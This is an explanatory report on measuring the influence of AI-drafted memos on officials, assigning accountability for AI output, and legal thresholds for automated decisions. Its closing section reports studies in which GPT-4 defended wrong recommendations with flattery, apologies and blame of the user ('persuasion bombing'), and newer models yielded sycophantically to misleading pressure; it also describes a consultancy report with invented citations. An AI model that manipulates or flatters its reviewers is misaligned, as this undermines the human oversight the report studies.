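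A further experiment found selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits existing beliefs. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, this pattern did not appear. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more wary. Institutions without a recent scandal may not see the same result. Selective adherence could also go unnoticed when the average effect is small, because a memo might have little effect on decisions about most applicants and a large effect on decisions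 about those the panel already distrusted.

### Real judges

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested influence in actual hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They studied a tool that scores arrested people on the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, then recommends either cash bail or release without payment. The tool assessed every case, but the researchers randomized whether the judge saw the result. Their published counts give the following rates.

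| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Release without payment | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The judge's agreement with the tool rose by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The bottom row doesn't show this effect because decisions moved towards bail in some cases and away from it in others, and the two movements cancelled out in the total. The judge's error rate stayed the same, so the influence brought no measurable benefit.

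The modest size of the effect seems typical. In their review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that such tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing rulings only modestly, if at all, and that large gaps remain in research on how judges respond to advice. The finding may not carry over to memos, because these tools mostly produce scores. A judge can disregard a score and still reason from the file, whereas a two-page memo also supplies the reasoning.

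The largest trial of a language model with judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group got the assistant with training tailored to it, another got AI access with general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Judges with the tailored training were more likely to adopt the tool. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that the tool and training together helped judges get through more cases, and that training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation.

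Speed matters a great deal in Pakistan's courts. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, compared with 22 in the EU, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. But the number of finished cases doesn't measure influence as defined here. A judge could decide twice as many cases with the same result in each, or the usual number with different results. An institution that pilots a tool to save time should also compare the outcomes of decisions made with and without it.

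### Weight of advice

The easiest measurement for an institution to make itself is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first judgement toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. To measure it, an official reads the file and writes down a first estimate, then reads the AI output and writes down a final one.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised estimate − first estimate)

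Suppose a councillor puts the risk from a restaurant at 30 out of 100. The memo puts it at 80, and she settles on 60. She has moved 30 of the 50 points between her first figure and the memo's, so the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. A value of 0 would mean she didn't move, and 1 would mean she adopted the memo's figure.

The ratio is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If someone starts at 78, reads advice of 80 and ends at 84, the ratio is 3, although the estimate moved only 6 points. If they start at 80, the ratio is undefined. An office should set aside files where the gap is tiny, then report the median of the rest and how many files it set aside.

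People also change their minds just by rereading a file. To allow for this, the office can ask some officials for a second estimate without showing them the memo. If their estimates typically rise from 30 to 40, the memo probably accounts for only 20 points of the councillor's 30-point change.

Writing down a first estimate can itself reduce the memo's influence, because the councillor, having committed herself to 30, may defend that number. The panel in the restaurant case read the memo without first forming a view from the file, so the memo could set their starting point. For an office that normally works this way, the weight of advice will probably understate the memo's influence. The measure also requires a number from the memo, which the office can get by having the model output a risk score alongside its prose.

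### Withholding the memo at random

Randomly withholding AI memos measures their influence in ordinary practice more faithfully. The office produces a memo for every file but randomly selects which files go to the decision-maker with the memo attached. It then compares the decisions made with and without memos.

Suppose a licensing authority does this with 400 files. Panels refuse 92 of the 200 applications that came with a memo, or 46%, and 76 of the 200 that came without, or 38%. The difference is 8 percentage points, but two random groups of files would differ somewhat even if the memo had no influence. The usual 95% margin is

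1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6 points either way. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a reduction of 1.6 points and an increase of 17.6.

The authority's trial was too small to show whether the memo affects decisions, so it would be a mistake for a manager to read the result as "no significant effect" and close the matter. The data fit an effect of 16 points exactly as well as they fit zero. If the true figure is near the top of the range, the memo is causing more than one refusal in every six files.

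It could have worked this out beforehand. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For these refusal rates, the number of files needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 590

The authority would need nearly 1,200 files in all. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a difference of 4 points would take about four times as many.

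Based on the Dane County figures, an inexpensive improvement would be to have the model also record a recommendation on the files where the office withholds its memo. The office could then compare how often panels agree with the model when they see its memo and when they don't. Agreement can change a lot while the refusal rate stays flat. The office could also break the result down by type of applicant to check for selective adherence.

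The trial's result can be spoiled by what officials do when they have no memo. Giving them ten minutes with the sixty-page file compares AI advice with skimming, while giving them an afternoon compares it with reading. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the office has to choose one and say which, because what officials would have decided without the memo depends on the choice.

The other problem is carry-over. An officer who has read fifty AI memos may start to look for "patterns of escalation" in files that come without one, which would make the groups' decisions more alike and the memo's effect seem smaller. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people see an algorithm's output repeatedly. One remedy is to randomise people instead of files, as the Pakistani trial did. This reduces statistical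 power because decisions by the same officer resemble each other. If each officer handles 20 files and the correlation between decisions by the same officer is 0.05, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many files, or about 1,150 per group instead of 590.

Applicants may object to a lottery deciding how the council handles their files. If the council had good evidence that the memo improved decisions, withholding it would be hard to justify, but the council would also have less need for a trial. Without such evidence, neither group is clearly worse off, and a person decides every case in both groups.

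### Bodies that decide few cases

A small council might hear 40 contested licences a year and would need about thirty years to collect 1,200 files. By then the model, the law and all the councillors would have changed. A one-year trial with 20 files in each group would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so it could detect only a very large effect. Such a council should not run the trial and announce a null result.

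Several councils that use the same tool and apply the same law can pool their files, randomizing separately within each council so that a strict council doesn't distort the comparison. Replacing the yes-or-no vote with a risk rating also helps, because the rating shows a change from 30 to 60 even when the vote would stay the same.

Closed cases are probably the most useful resource. A council can take 30 of them, remove the outcomes and have ten officers or councillors assess each one, five with an AI memo and five without. This produces 300 assessments in a few weeks without putting any applicant at risk. Because both groups judge the same cases, differences between cases mostly don't affect the comparison. However, participants know it is an exercise and may read more carefully than they would on a busy day, so the result is more likely to understate the memo's influence than to exaggerate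 it.

An average effect of 8 points means that the memo changed some refusals, but it doesn't identify which ones. To establish what happened to a particular restaurant, the court still has to rely on drafts, prompts and the councillors' own account.

### Planting known errors

Weight of advice and random withholding measure how far people follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. An institution can find out whether people follow it when it is wrong by planting known errors in its output and counting how many they catch.

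The errors should resemble the ones the tool really makes, and the office should count each kind separately. A wrong date is fairly easy to spot, but a missing change of ownership is much harder. An officer who catches nine out of ten wrong dates and one out of ten omissions would average 50%, which may look respectable, but would probably still have passed the restaurant memo.

Small samples are a problem here too. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their observed rate is 70%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The observed rate can also be used to estimate how many genuine errors reviewers miss. If they catch 70% of the planted errors and have also found 21 genuine ones, there were probably about 30 genuine errors, of which they missed nine. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. People who invent errors for a test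 tend to make them too obvious, which makes the estimate of missed errors too low.

Planting an error in a live memo is ethically difficult because the error might change the real decision. If the council inserts a false complaint and nobody notices, a restaurant owner could lose her licence because of a test. The false statement might also stay in the file, where another official or another AI summary could pick it up years later. And a public body would have knowingly given its own decision-makers false information, which would be very hard to defend in court.

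There is still a serious case for live testing. The AI already makes errors in live files, and people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Airports have dealt with a similar dilemma by projecting fake images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. The software reveals the fake once the screener has responded, so the passenger loses only a few seconds, if that.

Planting an error to test a reviewer is acceptable if the error is removed before anyone acts on it. A council could test an officer's checking this way. The software would plant an error in the draft memo, wait for the officer to approve or correct the draft, then reveal the error and produce a clean version for the panel. A second person would keep a list of everything planted and confirm its removal. The method doesn't work for the councillors on the panel, because their reading is the last step before the vote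 and there would be no chance to correct the error afterwards. The council should test them with closed or invented cases instead.

Staff deserve to know that such tests occur, though not when. The results should not go into individual disciplinary files. An officer who misses six of ten planted omissions may be careless, but if her colleagues also miss six, the cause is more likely a lack of time or the way the memo presents its sources. Punishing individuals would also teach staff to hunt for planted errors, which is a different skill from reading a file.

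### Whether the influence is good

A large effect may be welcome, because good advice moves people too. A weight of advice of 0.9 would be alarming for the memo the panel read, which left out the change of ownership, but very good for the owner if the memo had included it. The calculations above can't distinguish between these cases.

Later events sometimes show whether an AI tool's influence made decisions more accurate. In Dane County, the researchers could check whether people the judge released turned up in court. Nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released, but randomly withholding the tool's output still let the researchers compare error rates. That is how they know the tool influenced the judge without making the judge more accurate. Licensing decisions offer much less to check, because nobody learns how a restaurant would have behaved if a panel refuses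 its application, and people may disagree about how much noise is too much.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge influence when nobody agrees on the right answer, by comparing it with the influence of a process that most people would accept as fair. That process is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. A random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and states its views again. If talking to a model shifts opinion in roughly the same direction as the poll does, that is some reason to think the model is informing people, while a shift in a different direction is a reason to investigate.

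One study used 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as voting rules, energy and chatbots. Each of its 4,088 participants talked to one of six models. Three quarters discussed the proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The models had no instruction to persuade, yet about 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The average shift on each proposal correlated positively with the shift in the original poll. The control group showed no such correlation, so the content of the discussion seems to have mattered.

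The match was incomplete, because deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while conversations with the models left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter their users' existing opinions more than a group of opponents would, though they didn't test this. They also warn that a model can move people in the same direction as deliberation by quite different means, and that when the two diverge, the model's influence may occasionally be based on better information. The briefing material also depends on experts' choices, and the results cover only Americans. The benchmark is probably most useful as a warning, since a model that consistently pulled opinion away from the deliberative result would call for an explanation, especially on questions that affect its maker's profits.

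It also measures average opinion on public policy, so a council could not apply it directly to a licensing file. But the council could borrow the method. For a handful of closed cases, one group would read the AI memo, while another would have a full day with the file and hear the best arguments from the applicant and the objectors. In the restaurant case, the first group would presumably move towards refusal, while the second would reach page 41 and probably move the other way. Because this takes a day of several people's time, the council should reserve it for the kinds of file where its other measurements show that the memo moves people most.

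## Settling in advance who answers for AI output

When an AI-written memo contributes to a bad decision, everyone who handled the memo has a reason to blame someone else. An institution should therefore settle who answers for such memos before anyone relies on one.

A hypothetical benefits case involves more parties than the restaurant case. A woman claims housing support from a county benefits office. Applicants must have lived in the county for the past year, and the rules allow absences of up to eight weeks, not counting time in hospital. She was away for eleven weeks. An office assistant clicks "summarise" in the case-management software, which sends the woman's forty-page file to a general-purpose model. The model produces a one-page memo that recommends refusal, citing her eleven-week absence and the eight-week limit. A decision officer signs the refusal that afternoon. The memo omits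 a letter on page 23 of the file from the out-of-state hospital where she spent nine of the eleven weeks.

A consultancy had set up the software and written the standing instruction that goes to the model with every file. The instruction is to write a single page that gives the grounds for refusal first.

### Six candidates for one memo

| Candidate | What they knew | What they could have prevented | What consequence can reach them |
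|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant who ran the summary | That a model wrote the memo | Very little, since others chose the tool and the instruction | Retraining or discipline |
| Officer who signed | The memo, and any pages of the file she opened | This refusal, if she had time to read the file | A successful appeal, discipline |
| Benefits office | Caseloads, and complaints across many claims | Most refusals of this kind, by allowing more time or dropping the tool | Overturned decisions, audit findings, compensation |
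| Consultancy | The wording of the instruction | The slant towards refusal in every memo | Withheld fees, a contract claim, lost work |
| Software supplier | How often the feature omits things, if it ever tested this | Omissions common to all its customers | Contract claims up to a cap, and a regulator's penalties in some places |
| Model developer | That its models sometimes omit things, but nothing about this office | The general rate of omissions | Almost nothing for a single memo |

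The assistant is the easiest to discipline, although the assistant had the least power to prevent what happened. The claimant can challenge only the officer's decision and the office, because she has no contract with anyone else on the list. If the office's contracts don't oblige the consultancy and the supplier to answer questions, the office will have no better explanation at the appeal than the restaurant panel had.

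The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the slant towards refusal, that is the consultancy, which could reword its instruction in an hour and improve every later memo. For a single odd omission, it is probably the officer with the file in front of her. Nobody can tell from one memo which kind of error it contains, so somebody has to count errors across many memos before the principle can be applied. The principle also determines only who pays, and the claimant is owed an explanation as well.

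### Making the signer answer for everything

The simplest rule is that whoever signs a decision answers for everything written to support it, whether by a person or an AI. The claimant then knows whom to name in her appeal, and nobody has to reconstruct how the memo was produced before holding someone to account. The signer also has a reason to read the file and to complain about a tool that produces bad memos.

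Lawyers already work under a version of this rule. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The rule works fairly well against precedents that a chatbot invented, because a lawyer can check in a minute or two whether a case exists.

Omissions take much longer to find. Suppose the decision officer signs 30 decisions a week and needs two minutes for each page of a forty-page file. Reading alone would take her

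30 × 40 × 2 = 2,400 minutes

or 40 hours, a full working week before she has written anything. If the office bought the tool so that she could sign 30 decisions a week instead of 15, it has already spent the time that the rule assumes she has. Punishing her for the omission would make her a moral crumple zone, in Elish's phrase.

The rule may even make officers rely on the memo more. An officer who wrongly follows the memo makes the same mistake everyone else would have made, but if she wrongly overrules it, the mistake is hers alone. When she has no time to find out whether she or the memo is right, following the memo is safer for her, even though it is no safer for the claimant.

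These objections justify attaching conditions to the rule, not abandoning it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions, lists usable conditions in its definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, have training, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The law applies this definition to reviews that a person requests after an adverse decision, and requires them only as far as is "commercially reasonable", but an office can apply the same conditions to the original signature. The signer answers for the memo if the conditions were met. If they weren't, she answers for having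 signed it, and the manager who set her caseload answers for the rest.

If lack of time excuses an officer from checking a memo, every officer could claim it. Institutions can prevent this by requiring officers to report in writing when they can't check what they are signing. If a manager receives such a report and changes nothing, responsibility for unchecked memos moves to the manager. An officer who never reported the problem keeps more of that responsibility.

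### When the law treats influence as large enough

An office can divide responsibility internally as it likes, but some laws impose duties once an AI output has enough influence on a decision. The threshold varies widely from law to law.

The EU's best-known threshold comes from a dispute over credit scores. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that it had supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

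That conclusion depended heavily on the German court's report that a poor score led lenders to refuse "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in accountability, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision Making Under the GDPR*. If only the lender had made a decision, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not have given one because it generally didn't know how the agency reached the score. The court closed the gap by holding that the agency, which could explain the score, had itself made a decision. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a bill separate from its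 changes to the AI Act.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems for certain purposes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It exempts a system from that class if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks. It never covers a system that profiles people. Suppliers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify.

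These duties have not started yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Legislators kept the requirement that suppliers register systems they consider exempt, which the Commission had wanted to drop, so a regulator can at least see who relies on the exemption. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems already on the market when the duties began, so an office buying a new tool may not get the extra years.

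US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It contains the "principal basis" test that VA applies. Under this test, an agency can treat the file, rather than the summary, as the basis of a decision. A use can still be high-impact even if a human oversees it. Agencies had until April 2026 to implement the required safeguards.

Colorado's 2024 AI act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). That act never took effect, and the governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026. The new test is whether an output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a minimal factor and also affects the outcome, for example by recommending, scoring or ranking. Incidental, trivial and clerical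 uses don't count. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's attorney general has been writing rules on how to prove that an AI output materially influenced a decision. Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that the August draft offered two possible standards and asked the public to choose. Under a revised draft issued on October 6, a regulator would presume material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The organisation could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated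 Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it would apply even when a reviewer reached the same answer independently.

In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 76% of the cases where the judge saw it and 70% of the cases where the judge did not. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the recommendation, but a presumption like Colorado's would flag every case where the judge saw the recommendation and made a matching decision.

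Crenshaw is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. The presumption still seems reasonable, because it settles who must produce evidence, and only the organisation has any. An officer who writes down her view of the file before opening the memo would have a good rebuttal. The attorney general had to adopt final rules by January 1, 2027.

California's privacy regulations set a much higher threshold for coverage, and their requirements for automated decisions also begin on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the requirements apply when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. CCIA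 (2026), a technology industry association, wants Colorado to tighten its threshold and cites California's as a comparison. California's test still covers decisions that an officer signs without analysing anything, because signing alone does not count as human involvement.

### The benefits memo under all five tests

The table applies each test to the memo as written and to a version without its last line, the recommendation to refuse. Both versions mention the eleven weeks and omit the hospital letter.

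| Test | Status in early December 2026 | Memo that recommends refusal | Same memo without the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA: the decision "draws strongly" on the output | In force | Possibly an automated decision, if refusal almost always follows such a memo | Harder to show, because the memo names no outcome |
| EU AI Act: exempt if it does not materially influence the outcome | Applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 | High-risk | Possibly exempt as preparatory work, unless it profiles the claimant |
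| M-25-21: "a principal basis" | In force, for federal agencies only | Probably high-impact, if the office were federal | Arguable, since the agency can call the file the basis |
| Colorado: more than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Covered, if the office counts as a "deployer" | Probably outside, if staff use the tool solely to summarise |
| California: no real human involvement | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Outside, because the rules cover larger businesses and not public benefits | Outside for the same reason |

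Several entries are conditional. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another, and a court might not extend it to a memo that an office's own staff requested. Colorado's law covers public benefits but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". A county office might argue that it isn't one, but a company that handles claims for the county would find that argument hard to make. A large private lender in California that used a similar memo to refuse a loan would fall under the rules if its officer read only the memo, but not if the officer analysed the file.

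A supplier can remove the recommendation from its template in an afternoon. Doing so weakens the case for coverage under four of the five tests, but the officer is still likely to refuse, because the memo still sets eleven weeks beside a limit of eight. The Colorado General Assembly excluded from its law tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A claimant could reply that stating she was over the limit is itself a classification, which would put the memo back within the law, but she would have to win that argument first.

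The office would do better to set its own threshold. It could assume that any AI text an officer reads before deciding is influential until a trial shows otherwise. It could then withhold both versions at random, as described for the licensing authority, to find out whether the bare summary leads to fewer refusals.

### The Deloitte refund

Contracts can also settle who answers for AI output. In the best-known example, Australia's employment department agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then found that it cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

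In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department held the licence for the tool. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, reportedly about A$98,000, and the department said the recommendations had not changed. Rudge noticed that the corrected version replaced some of the invented references with several real ones each, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source.

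This arrangement worked in some respects as a way of assigning responsibility. Everyone knew which firm was responsible, and the contract let the department impose a consequence within months and without a lawsuit. But the firm repaid less than a quarter of its fee, and an outsider found the errors. The department was also poorly placed to hold the firm to account, since a department that has published a report and plans to use it has little reason to look for deeper faults. The jobseekers whose penalties the report concerned had no part in the settlement.

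Invented references are also unusually easy to prove. If Deloitte's report had cited only real sources and left out the most important one, the department would have struggled to identify a breach.

In response, the Australian government wrote in its November 2025 plan for AI in the public service that it expects consultants to be open about their use of AI and to remain responsible for their work. The government's Digital Transformation Agency had already given departments model contract clauses for requiring suppliers to notify them of AI use.

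The benefits office could also negotiate a contract that lets it withhold part of the consultancy's fee until it has tested the standing instruction on closed cases, and that requires the consultancy to explain the instruction's wording to a tribunal if a claimant appeals. That duty should last until people can no longer challenge the decisions, which may be well after the consultancy has finished the job.

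### What suppliers and developers accept

Companies that supply AI models generally decline responsibility for the accuracy of their output. OpenAI's consumer terms of 2024 required users to check output for accuracy and warned them not to rely on it as their sole source of truth. They also prohibited using output about a person for purposes that could affect that person legally or materially, such as decisions about housing or insurance. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. If the assistant had pasted the woman's file into a personal account under those terms, the office would have had practically no claim against OpenAI.

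In Colorado, such a prohibition could help keep a chatbot outside the law even if staff ignore it. The law excludes chatbots whose usage policy forbids using their output in important decisions, provided nobody markets, configures or intends them for that use. Someone could argue from the words "intended by a person" that the assistant's own intention brings the chatbot back under the law, but nobody has tested this in court.

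Business contracts are somewhat more generous. Large suppliers commonly promise to defend customers against copyright claims over output, but not against claims that the output was wrong. Developers of general-purpose models have a fair argument for this limit, because they can't foresee every use and unlimited liability would make the product very expensive. The argument is much weaker for a software supplier that advertises a "summarise" button to benefits offices, because that supplier knows the use and can test for it.

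Colorado's law takes roughly the same approach. A developer must provide documentation only for the uses it marketed, configured or licensed the product for, and the documentation must cover known limitations and instructions for human review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included an example similar to the benefits software, in which a company builds an application on other firms' language models. The company would have to obtain, as far as possible, any documentation those firms had created under the law and pass it on to its customers.

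Under the same draft, an organisation would be in breach if it could not explain how the tool had materially influenced a decision, so answering only that "the software recommended it" would amount to admitting a breach.

The consequences are weaker than the duties. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If a violation looks curable, the organisation normally gets 60 days to fix it first. The law gives the claimant no new right to sue. In discrimination cases under existing law, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer by their share in the violation, and a contract generally can't make one party liable for the other's acts. These protections don't cover an ordinary mistake such as a missing hospital letter.

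AI companies also publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and these differ on persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in 2023 but removed it from its framework in April 2025, preferring to address it through rules on model behaviour and use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitment, saying that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough.

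The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly overrides these choices. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation, which includes strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed, so OpenAI has to assess this risk for the EU even though it dropped it from its own framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley.

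A judge or minister is presumably a high-stakes decision-maker, so the code's wording comes closer to institutional decisions than most. But it concerns strategic distortion, and nobody tried to deceive the benefits officer. A developer could meet all of these commitments while its model kept omitting hospital letters. The office should therefore ask its software supplier for omission rates on files like its own, which would be better evidence about its memos than a developer's manipulation tests.

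### An allocation for the benefits office

The county could adopt the following allocation before it switches the tool on. Each row names only one post or company, because naming several would recreate the problem of many hands.

| Matter | Who answers | To whom | What they must be able to produce | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool and permitted uses | Director of benefits | The county's elected board | The written decision and test results from closed cases | Censure, withdrawal of the tool |
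| Standing instruction to the model | Consultancy | Director of benefits, and a tribunal on request | Every version of the wording, with reasons | Correction at its own cost, loss of the held-back fee |
| Sending the complete file | Assistant | Team leader | A list of the documents sent | Retraining |
| Time to check memos | Head of casework | County auditor | Caseload figures and officers' written warnings | Lower caseloads by order of the director, a poor appraisal |
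| The refusal and its reasons | Decision officer | Appeal tribunal | The page of the file that supports each reason | Overturned decision; discipline only if she had time to check |
| Omissions that recur across memos | Software supplier | Director of benefits | Omission rates for each version, within ten working days | Repair, reduced fees, termination |
| Changes to the underlying model | Software supplier | Director of benefits | Notice before the change, and repeated tests | Return to the earlier version, or suspension |
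| Anything not listed | Director of benefits | The county's elected board | An explanation of the harm and of why no row covered it | Compensation from the director's budget, a new row |

The last row matters most, because nobody can list every failure in advance. The model developer has no row because the office has no contract with it and the supplier chose the model. In the case of the woman with the hospital letter, the officer answers for the refusal, the head of casework for the thirty decisions a week, and the consultancy for an instruction that put grounds for refusal first. The office should reconsider her claim without waiting for them to agree on their shares of responsibility.

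## Making human review an effective check

The county holds the decision officer accountable for a refusal if she had time to check the memo, but it doesn't tell her how to check it. The easiest way is to type a question under the memo, such as "Are you sure this claimant broke the residence rule?", and read the reply.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did much the same in a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. They had to recommend one of a fictional company's three clothing brands for investment. As Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI*, each consultant worked from fictional interview notes and business data, with a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and wrote a memo to the chief executive. The memo's score depended on whether it recommended the correct brand and how persuasive it was.

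The researchers deliberately chose a problem that was too hard for GPT-4. It comes from a BCG experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer than those working without it. Hila Lifshitz, who worked on both studies, notes that evaluators still rated the AI users' answers as more persuasive because they were so well written.

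The consultants questioned GPT-4's advice by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies and proposing alternatives. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and catalogued 14 persuasive tactics in the replies, sorted under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. The examples below come from Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

| Appeal | What the replies contained | How it could mislead a reviewer |
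|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Apologies that made an error sound minor, conspicuous calculations, blame for the user ("it seems you did not provide any financial data") | The error seems to have been dealt with |
| Logic | Comparisons, precise-looking figures, new framings of the same analysis | More material looks like more evidence |
| Emotion | Agreement ("You are correct in your assessment"), the user's own wording, talk of what "we" should do | The reviewer thinks the model has accepted the objection |

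When a consultant first challenged GPT-4's recommendation, it typically repeated the recommendation with more statistics. After further questions, its replies added apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant still objected, the replies combined more and more of these tactics until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* stresses the volume of unrequested data and analysis. Volume also gave AI its lead over elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

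Walsh puts the number of consultants in the study at 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. Most likely, 244 consultants did the exercise with GPT-4, and the researchers analysed how 72 of them tried to validate its answers. The total of 4,339 prompts fits this reading, since it averages about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, which is a lot for one exercise. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, counts 132 attempts at validation, or nearly two for each of the 72.

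The study tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, and had no human advisers for comparison. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) points out that language models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. A junior consultant whose manager questioned her recommendation would probably also come back with a longer argument for it. Downes also doubts that the exercise had a correct answer. The 19-point difference is some evidence that it did, because consultants working without GPT-4 are unlikely to have matched an arbitrary answer so much more often than those using it. However, they may have shared the designers' way of thinking.

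A catalogue of tactics also doesn't measure how often they worked. An office would want to know how many consultants gave up a correct judgement because of a reply, and counting the apologies and statistics in the replies can't show that.

### Models that change their answers too easily

Tests of newer models have found the opposite fault. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion*, a 2026 article from A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, reports that persistent misleading arguments can sway even leading models. It describes a test from *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), which challenged models over several turns with both sound and misleading arguments and found a trend in newer models towards sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. University of Arizona researchers found that seven models gave way to misinformed pressure, a weakness that University of Arizona News says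 one-off interactions might not reveal.

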